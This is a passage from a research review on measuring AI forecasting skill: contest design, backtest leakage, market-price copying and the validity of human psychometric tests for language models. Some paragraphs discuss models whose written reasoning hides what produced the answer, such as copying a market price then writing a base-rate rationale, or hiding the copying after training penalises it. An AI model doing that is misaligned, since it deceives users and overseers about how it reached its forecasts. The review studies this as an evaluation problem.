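No published study appears to have scored model-written rationales on these sixty patterns and compared the scores with the models' accuracy. The closest is *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on past questions and lets them use only articles published before a simulated date. In some conditions, the agents also drew a graph of the events they thought would lead to the outcome. After the outcome was known, a separate AI system built a reference graph, and the researchers checked how many of its five most important events each agent had included.

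Agents that could not search for articles included almost the same share of the key events when their forecasts were correct (5.1%) as when they were wrong (4.7%). For agents that both searched and drew graphs, the figures were 10.8% and 8.0%. The difference was larger for these agents' sources, 62.6% of which also appeared in the reference evidence when the forecast was correct, compared with 48.0% when it was wrong. Drawing the graph did not help the agents choose the right answer, as those that did both were correct 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for those that only searched.

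These gaps are weak evidence that good reasoning goes with good forecasts. The reference graph describes how the actual outcome came about, so an agent that expected that outcome is more likely to have listed the right events, even if it was guessing. Human checkers also accepted only 68% of the reference events they reviewed. And nobody can use the method to tell beforehand which forecasts to trust, because the reference graph can't be built until the question resolves.

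To test the text score directly, researchers could collect many forecasts from one model, on questions whose answers it could not know, and check whether the forecasts with better text scores were more accurate. Comparing different models would be less informative, because a more capable model may write and forecast better for unrelated reasons.

The result will probably be weaker in AI models than in people. A user can ask a model to cite a comparison class, mention the time left, consider the opposing case and avoid sounding certain, and the model can do all this even when its probability is poor. If every rationale contains these patterns, the text scores will hardly differ. By the usual formula for range restriction, cutting the spread of text scores to a quarter of its original size would reduce a correlation of 0.51 to about 0.15. The correlation would be lower still if the remaining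 differences were less informative than they were in people.

The text score also works best for people at the bottom of the scale, where they wrote a hasty sentence or said they had followed their gut. Language models seldom write like that unless asked, so that range may contain almost no model responses.

Length is an even worse guide to judgment in models. Among people, longer rationales were a weak sign of a better forecaster (0.24), perhaps because writing them takes effort, but a model can produce 500 words almost as easily as 50. Training a model on human ratings like those in the tournament would mostly reward longer explanations.

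An approved method can be wrong for a particular question. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) found that comparisons with historical cases worked best on some kinds of forecasting question, while market prices or cautious default forecasts worked better on others. A rationale that relies on historical cases still gets credit for statistical reasoning, even when a market price would have been more accurate.

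The scoring can also go wrong. When Karvetski and colleagues asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, it labeled the forecast and rationale as clearly mismatched in 497 of 500 cases. Comparing models this way would require keeping the scoring model and its instructions fixed.

A deeper problem is that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that agents can reach conclusions their earlier steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the right answer yet. For example, a model could copy a market price and then write a plausible account of base rates that leads to the same number.

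Training could widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and the judgment behind it. If a developer penalized a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned copying a market price, the model might stop copying, or it might keep copying and stop mentioning it. The written reasoning could look the same in both cases. Rewarding models for good scores on their written reasoning would create a similar incentive to change the text without changing the judgment.

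The text score could still be useful even if a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. People also justify their forecasts after the fact, and their rationales still predict accuracy, presumably because careful people tend to write careful explanations. But a language model can write an equally careful explanation for a good forecast and a bad one. Researchers would have to check for each model whether the score correlates with accuracy, and check again after any training that rewarded or penalized what the model wrote.

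## How accurately models forecast, and what the contests measure

Researchers need a trustworthy measure of how well language models forecast before they can learn whether any trait predicts good judgment in them. The main contests use only questions about events that haven't happened yet, because a model may have read about past events in training. This is slower than scoring models on past events, since researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

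### How old questions give away their answers

Backtesting means asking a forecaster about past events as though they hadn't happened yet. A careful researcher chooses events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways backtesting can go wrong.

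Cutoff dates are approximate. OpenAI gives October 2023 for GPT-4o, and the model's first reply to the researchers was that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they gave the cutoff as November 2023 in the prompt, it replied with the correct date, 15 November. This might have been a lucky guess, because newspapers had reported in October that the meeting was planned.

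Web searches leak more information about outcomes. Forecasting systems need news, and although search engines can restrict results by date, pages often change after their stated date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and asked for results from before that month, but got a page dated January that mentioned the prize. Even a correctly dated page can reveal something about later events, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology.

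The choice of questions can also leak the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions that have already resolved, including "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have resolved as "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another allowed this kind of deduction. If a system with a Brier score of 0.20 (on the 0-to-1 scale used throughout this section) answered a tenth of its questions perfectly this way, its score would improve to 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is as large as the gap between the best model and superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

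Several early claims that AI had matched expert forecasters came from backtests. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, describes one in which a model scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The model was ahead only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and the result did not hold up on other questions.

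### Three live contests

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For the other half, a program uses templates and public data to write dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming period than its recent average. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

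Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. Dataset questions have no price, so it estimates their difficulty from forecasters who answered more than one set. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on a set from 2024, and an older model scores 0.14 on that set and 0.20 on a set from 2026. The newer set looks 0.06 harder. A new model that scores 0.15 on the newer set would score about 0.09 on the older one, slightly better than the superforecasters, although the new model and the superforecasters never answered the same question.

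The older model's knowledge goes out of date, which makes the newer set of questions look harder than it is and the new model look better than it is. The Institute limits this problem by excluding models from the calculation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which people and AI systems, known as bots, answer the same questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters with strong track records have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots answer in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't determine which bots are included.

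If the event happens, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots said 60% and the professionals said 66%, the bots score −9.5. A score of 0 is a tie.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which tests models on live questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Every model gets the same news and market prices, so differences in score reflect how well a model uses information rather than how well it searches for it. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market price 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The models tested are now more than a year old, but the design remains useful.

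### Models and people in December 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in these contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, so a difference like the one observed would be common between equally accurate forecasters. It was between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

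*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals had beaten the bot team by 0.26 points per question.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
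| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

A gap of 0.26 is the difference between giving the eventual outcome 60% and giving it 59.8%. The last interval in the table is derived from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, and it is wide enough that either side could be clearly better. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. They may have had help, though, since *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters use language models too.

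The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and bots, shows the same trend. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and the spring one had more than a thousand human entrants, so winning always takes some luck. But bots have also done well further down the table. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five in the top ten on 20 August. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

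These results come mostly from specialised systems that combine language models with search and other tools. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

### What a copied price earns

For every market question, ForecastBench gives tournament entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can score well just by submitting that price. In an invented example, a copier submits the price, while an independent system is given no prices and estimates probabilities from the news.

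| Outcome | Price and copier's forecast | Copier's Brier score | Independent forecast | Independent Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| No | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
| No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.136 | | 0.163 |

The system that copies the market price looks like the better forecaster, although all the judgment came from the people who set the price. If the price hasn't moved by the due date, subtracting the market's Brier score gives the copier 0 and the independent system 0.027, where lower is better. The 0 shows that the copier added nothing, but it still ranks first. *Beyond Brier* makes the general point that subtracting the market's score on each question shifts all the average scores by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same as long as everyone answers the same questions.

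In 2025, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had the best market score of any model on ForecastBench, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices included in its instructions. A high correlation alone is weak evidence of copying the prices, because many prices are close to 0% or 100% and any well-informed forecaster will roughly agree with them. But GPT-4.5 gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

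Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench to see how many entrants do better than copying. The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index, where higher is better, so Dominus calculated what a pure copier would get. These were the market scores in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |
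| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown ten days earlier | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |

Seeing the market price improved the test models' scores by about 16 points, though copying it exactly would have improved them more. Without the price, the models barely outperformed someone who always says 50%. This was partly because they had no access to news, as well as because of poor judgment. Even a superforecaster would struggle after a year without news, and a market price reflects a lot of it.

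Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better, after allowing for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate by about 0.008 on the Brier score, so some of the 442 may have lost only because the price they were shown was old. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no better than copying the older price would have.

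Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that neither result needs a correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled the two out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited in 2024 before anyone had a score. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute named in July because it topped the market rankings, so its result still partly reflects the luck of being the best of many.

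### Good Judgment's objections and the Institute's answers

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared a week after the parity announcement. The company has a commercial interest in whether the parity claim holds, but most of its objections can be checked.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the superforecasters in the comparison forecast only once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. In forecasting tournaments with people, both teamwork and updating are associated with better scores. The Institute had already acknowledged part of this problem, saying that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment answers that another one-off round would fix the problem only temporarily.

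The superforecasters had some of the benefits of a group, because the benchmark uses the median of 39 people's forecasts. They also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A larger problem is that their market score comes from just 57 resolved questions. Their advantage over the market was 0.017 and Cassi's was 0.022, and the uncertainty in the difference is more than twice the difference itself.

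The age of the human forecasts has also confused readers of the leaderboard. In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, though nobody had changed a forecast. It fell because the index adds the market's average error back in before taking a square root, and that average had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. Scores from different months therefore can't be compared.

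Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. One market question is whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and a sports database would help a great deal in answering it. The company's clients ask about new situations with little data. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that parity extends to the clients' questions, but it isn't evidence that superforecasters would beat the models on them. Good Judgment says they have done so in its own work, though it admits the sample is small.

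Good Judgment says nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or copy market prices. The Institute had itself reported GPT-4.5's copying in October 2025, and its scoring lets a forecaster rank above the market only by beating it. But a system can beat the market slightly by starting from the market price and making a few good changes, which takes some judgment but much less than forecasting without the price. A leaderboard position doesn't show how much a system relied on the price.

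Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions as outside evidence. An AI system matched the market, and it wrote in its explanation for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters did better. For instance, they stayed at 100% before a rate cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, and the test was a backtest. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's statement that professionals had beaten bots in every contest "by a large margin", but the results of the two FutureEval seasons in 2026 don't fit that pattern.

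### Question types, tools and subjects

AI systems reached superforecasters' level on dataset questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models have an advantage because these questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens. Market questions more often concern one-off events and would be the better test of judgment, except that the instructions include the market price.

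FutureEval avoids that problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts, and it includes numerical questions. In spring 2026 the bot team did better than the professionals on numerical questions (3.5 points) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple choice (−5.0). There were only 99 questions, nine of them multiple choice, so Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight.

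Search and other tools matter more as the systems improve. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which all use the same instructions and a news search but different language models. The best of these came 2nd of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In the autumn contest, the five best elaborate systems beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots improve by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out, so that lead equals between six months and a year of their improvement. Letting a model reason for longer also helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared.

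Studying how models' traits relate to their forecasting is difficult because reasoning tests usually score a single language model, while many of the most accurate forecasts come from systems that combine several models with searches and statistical corrections. Metaculus's simple bots are a better match for such tests, though they are no longer the best forecasters.

Accuracy also varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 150 questions from 2025, 25 in each of six subjects, without giving them any news. On average, the models were right on 85% of the geopolitics questions and 47% of the finance questions. That gap is too large to be chance, but the geopolitics questions may have been easier, for example because "nothing happens" is usually the right answer. A market price for each question would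 have helped to show whether they were.

The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 was right on 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as its answer, the score could have been at most 0.34, because each correct answer would have added no more than 0.25 to the total before averaging, and each wrong one no more than 1. The model probably sometimes reported its confidence in "no" where the scoring expected the probability of "yes".

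Giving models news did not always improve their forecasts. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% on finance questions but fell from 64% to 44% on entertainment questions. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme that recruits every spring. When given news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also called MATS, it answered "no".

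In Prophet Arena, some models were more accurate than the market when the event was far off, but the market was better in the final hours because traders reacted faster to news. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out forecasts from the last three hours. Their results also depend heavily on sports, which made up 76% of the events. Paleka and colleagues make a similar criticism of ForecastBench, where half the question bank concerns armed conflict and security. But the benchmark was designed to draw the same number of questions from each source, so the questions forecasters see should be more varied than the bank.

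### How many questions it takes

Two forecasters' scores differ from question to question partly by luck, and the closer they are in skill, the more questions it takes to separate them. The spring FutureEval result gives a sense of the numbers. Its margin of error implies that the gap between the two teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% level, a contest needs about this many questions:

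(2.8 × 18 / gap)²

| True gap per question | Example | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% against 54% | about 25 |
| 5 points | 60% against 57% | about 100 |
| 2 points | 60% against 58.8% | about 640 |
| 1 point | 60% against 59.4% | about 2,500 |

In 2025 professionals led by close to 20 points, a gap large enough to detect with about a hundred shared questions a season. That is far too few questions to tell who is ahead now. Comparing two single bots should take more questions than comparing two teams, because averaging a team's forecasts removes some of the noise. In spring 2026 the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points over as many as 297 questions, and Metaculus could not clearly tell any of them apart.

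These figures assume that questions are independent, and many aren't. If questions come in groups of ten that depend on a shared event, such as an election, and results within each group correlate at 0.2, then 500 questions provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

Contests also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose every answer depends on an election that either of two candidates is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain gets either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The gambler is a much worse forecaster but beats the honest one half the time, and in a contest with many gamblers, one of them will almost certainly come first. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current models gamble this way, but they recommend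 testing forecasters over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to win repeatedly.

### Whether a model's rank holds

People who forecast well on some questions tend to forecast well on others. If models have anything like a trait of good judgment, their rankings should be similarly stable from one set of questions to another.

Model rankings are fairly stable when the questions are of the same kind. The Institute's own analysis found that ForecastBench's market rankings after 50 days correlate between 0.8 and 0.9 with the rankings they are meant to predict, which is why ForecastBench lists new models only after 50 days. About 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there. The correlation includes models ranging from weak old ones to the best new ones, and this wide range makes the rankings look more stable than they are among the leaders.

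In FutureEval, the bots that did best on one set of questions also tended to do well on another. Metaculus chose its spring team of ten bots by their performance on questions that the professionals did not answer. Six of the ten also ranked in the top ten among bots on the questions that the professionals did answer, and the same two bots came first and second on both sets. With 173 bots in the contest, chance alone would have put fewer than one of the ten there on average.

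Stability across different kinds of question is harder to establish. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on ForecastBench's dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on its market questions. But GPT-4.5 was copying market prices, so this difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of question test separate skills. The leaderboard lists both scores for every entry, so anyone could calculate the correlation between them, but it would be hard to interpret while some entrants rely on market prices much more than others.

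The four models that Karkar and Chopra tested ranked differently from subject to subject. GPT-5 had the most correct answers in finance and the fewest in entertainment. These differences are little evidence about whether skill is general, because the models were almost equally good overall, with between 94 and 99 correct answers out of 150. With 25 questions per subject, luck alone will change the ranking of forecasters that close.

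Better evidence comes from systems that enter several contests. Cassi had the best market score on ForecastBench, came 6th of 173 in the spring FutureEval tournament and was 4th in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August. Mantic's bot came 4th in FutureEval and was 5th in the Cup on the same date. These contests differ in their questions, their scoring and whether they show entrants a market price, so doing well in all of them suggests some general skill. That skill may belong to the company as much as to any model, because Metaculus lets bot makers change their systems during a season, and they can replace a bot's language model without renaming the bot.

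## What happens when models take tests made for people

Giving a language model the Cognitive Reflection Test or a personality questionnaire takes minutes, and researchers can compare its score with decades of human results. Interpreting the score is harder, because the model may have read the questions and answers in training, and because psychologists designed the tests to measure differences between people rather than between models.

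### The bat and the ball

In the best-known item on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Many web pages print the bat-and-ball puzzle with its solution, so a model that answers "5 cents" may just be repeating the published answer. Changing the puzzle gives a better test of whether the model can solve it.

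| Version | Correct answer | Likely mistake | What the mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 cents | 10 cents | The model did the easy subtraction |
| New numbers: a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200, and the processor costs $40 more | $80 for the cooker | $160 | The same, and the model can't have copied the right answer |
| Trap removed: the bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 5 cents | The model recalled the famous solution |

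A model that gets the rice cooker puzzle right may have copied the method, even though it hasn't copied the number. After enough puzzles of this kind, it could learn to subtract and halve whenever it sees "more than". A model with that habit would get the version without the trap wrong.

The rice cooker example comes from *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), which used 150 reworded reflection questions, 50 for each of the three originals. It also included 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the 150 reflection questions. It answered 10.5% of all 200 questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT and 97% for GPT-4.

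GPT-3 could do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the words or numbers that set the trap, it got 86% to 100% right, depending on the type of item. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the original versions raised its score only to 18%.

A low rate of tempting mistakes doesn't always indicate care, though. In a companion study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), people gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time and the largest GPT-3 models 70% to 90%. The smallest models gave it less than 5% of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the question. Some got questions right by repeating a number from the prompt, which happens to work for the puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes.

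### When the famous answer is wrong

Newer models still make the opposite mistake, finding a trick where there isn't one. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a near-identical twin of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the twin, he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick.

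| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To check for memorised riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the twin. This is stronger evidence of recall than the overall gap, because it compares riddles that the models had memorised to different degrees.

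The comparison with people is less even, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't do the same for the models. They also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tested 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, found that prompts asking for structured thinking reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. The models in the riddle study also differed a good deal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally.

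A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve it in any form. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a control that moves the altered puzzle to a new setting but keeps its logic. If the model then solves it, the earlier failure probably came from its memory of the famous version. A forecaster with the same weakness might treat a new crisis as a repeat of a well-known one, but it isn't known whether models that fail these puzzles forecast worse.

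Leaked items affect knowledge tests as well as riddles. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and classed 13.8% of them as contaminated, including 66.7% of those in philosophy. When the researchers rewrote 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop may be because indirect questions are harder. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely. Rewording items is only a temporary fix, because the new versions can leak too. Hagendorff and Fabi's items were already public in 2023, so later models may have trained on them.

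### Perfect scores

GPT-4 got about 98.6% of the reworded reflection items right in 2023. Suppose one model gets 98% of such items right in the long run and another gets 99%. On the original three-item test, both would get a perfect score more than nine times in ten, so the test would almost never separate them. Scores can also cluster near the maximum on tests of other traits. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 42% of 24 models scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a word-association test of altruism.

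Numeracy tests would probably have the same problem. No published study appears to have given models the Berlin Numeracy Test or another standard numeracy test for people. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that models make errors such as treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and that their answers change with the phrasing of a problem. The 9.11 example became well known in 2024 and is a poor guide to the best current models. Sensitivity to phrasing is more relevant to forecasting, where the same probability question can be worded in many ways.

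Harder items would help, but they are difficult to write. According to *Illusions of reflection* (2025), a new reflection item must have an obvious wrong answer and a single right answer that a person can reach by thinking, and it must really differ from published items. Making the arithmetic harder isn't enough, because the item would then test mathematics instead of the habit of checking a first response.

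Broader tests of rationality have produced puzzling results. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored slightly lower than the company's ordinary model, V3. In Metaculus's forecasting contests, by contrast, letting a model reason for longer improved its forecasts in every pair of bots compared. A test that predicted forecasting accuracy should show a similar improvement, so the mixed scores hint that this test may not predict it, although the two comparisons used different models.

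### Wording, answer order and assigned personality

Models can change their answers when only incidental details of a question change, though people's answers also depend on wording. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) used the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person and save several. Some models called diverting it permissible but didn't divert it, while others called it wrong but diverted it. The first pattern is not a contradiction, since people may decline to do things they consider permissible. Most models also answered inconsistently when the researchers replaced the trolley with an aeroplane and kept the same choice. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, cite evidence that reordering the answer options in MMLU questions can lower models' scores.

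An instruction can also set a trait. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), researchers told models how open-minded to be, then gave them a personality questionnaire and arguments against their stated beliefs. Both the questionnaire scores and the rate of belief change followed the assigned level. A score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a company could raise its model's open-mindedness score by adding one sentence to them.

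The "open-mindedness" in that questionnaire is one of the Big Five personality traits and covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for art. It differs from actively open-minded thinking, which had a small correlation with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. None of these studies gave models the questionnaire for actively open-minded thinking or one for intellectual humility.

*MillStone* (2025) gives a model arguments on contentious issues, rather than a questionnaire, and records whether the model changes sides. It counts a model as open-minded on an issue if two different sets of arguments lead it to different positions, so a model that agrees with whatever it has just read would count as very open-minded. A good forecaster also has to resist weak arguments, so a useful test would vary the quality of the arguments and check whether strong ones move the model more than weak ones.

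### Whether the questions measure the same thing

Comparing scores between two groups requires measurement invariance. If a person and a model have the same level of a trait, the test should give them the same chances of each possible answer. A simple model of a questionnaire item makes this concrete:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The baseline is the average answer, and the loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose that on a five-point scale, people's answers to "I am talkative" have a baseline of 3 and a loading of 0.8. Someone one standard deviation above average in extraversion would answer 3.8 on average. A language model might also average 3.8 with a loading of zero, because it tends to agree with statements. Its score would then contain no information about extraversion.

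Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found an agreement bias, a tendency to agree with items whatever they say, in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Personality questionnaires include opposite items, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and reverse the scores of the second kind. A respondent who averages 4 out of 5 on the first kind and 3.5 on the second, which reverses to 2.5, has an agreement bias of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of 1.5, while the average among about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, which is higher than that of 89% of people but not extraordinary.

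The researchers then had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire 100 times under different personas, such as someone who loves to hike. People's answers fall into five fairly clean groups, one for each Big Five trait, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. A common index measures how well answers fit the expected structure, with 0.95 or more considered acceptable. When each trait had three sub-scales, people scored 0.90 and the models scored between 0.39 and 0.61. The models' fit was too poor for the researchers to run the usual formal comparison of loadings between groups.

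Yet the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70 to 0.94, which a researcher would normally accept. Answers can agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the trait. These models are old, and newer ones may fit the human pattern better, but anyone who gives them a human test should check whether they do.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people, and compared the models' rankings on the tests with their behavior in related tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues' position paper, the results did not support using the tests on models.

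### The case for human questionnaires

The best case that these questionnaires work comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 18 models, combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats to create 1,250 versions of each questionnaire. In GPT-4o, the scores from two Big Five questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average, and each trait correlated much less with the other four. Larger models did better than small ones. In models not trained to follow instructions, the correlations between the two questionnaires were close to zero.

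That is good evidence that a capable model can play a character consistently. But the variation came from the biographies, so the 0.90 means that a biography that made GPT-4o sound outgoing on one questionnaire also did so on the other. It doesn't show that the questionnaire distinguishes GPT-4o from Llama. To test criterion validity, the researchers compared the scores with 11 other questionnaires, on topics such as aggression and creativity, that the same model filled in under the same biography.

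In one test of behaviour, researchers assigned personality traits to a model and had it write social media posts, which reflected those traits. The study of assigned open-mindedness found much the same. An instruction can shape both a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour, so the two will agree whenever researchers vary the instruction. The answers and behaviour may still disagree when researchers compare different models under the same instruction, which is the comparison needed to choose a forecaster.

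Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report that four models met most standards of validity, including predictive validity. Their 13-item questionnaire covered how useful Amazon's product recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. Answers on usefulness and ease of use explained 44% of the variance in purchase intentions for GPT-4o and 60% for people.

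This test of "predictive validity" uses the model's answers to one part of a questionnaire to predict its answers to another part. GPT-4o rated its agreement with statements such as "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon", though it had never bought anything. The method also encourages consistent answers. The researchers chose the first answer at random and then showed the model its earlier answers as it continued, so a model that stayed consistent with them would do well.

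Li and colleagues also report that the models resemble people, because usefulness and ease of use both went with purchase intentions in every group. The sizes of the two effects suggest otherwise:

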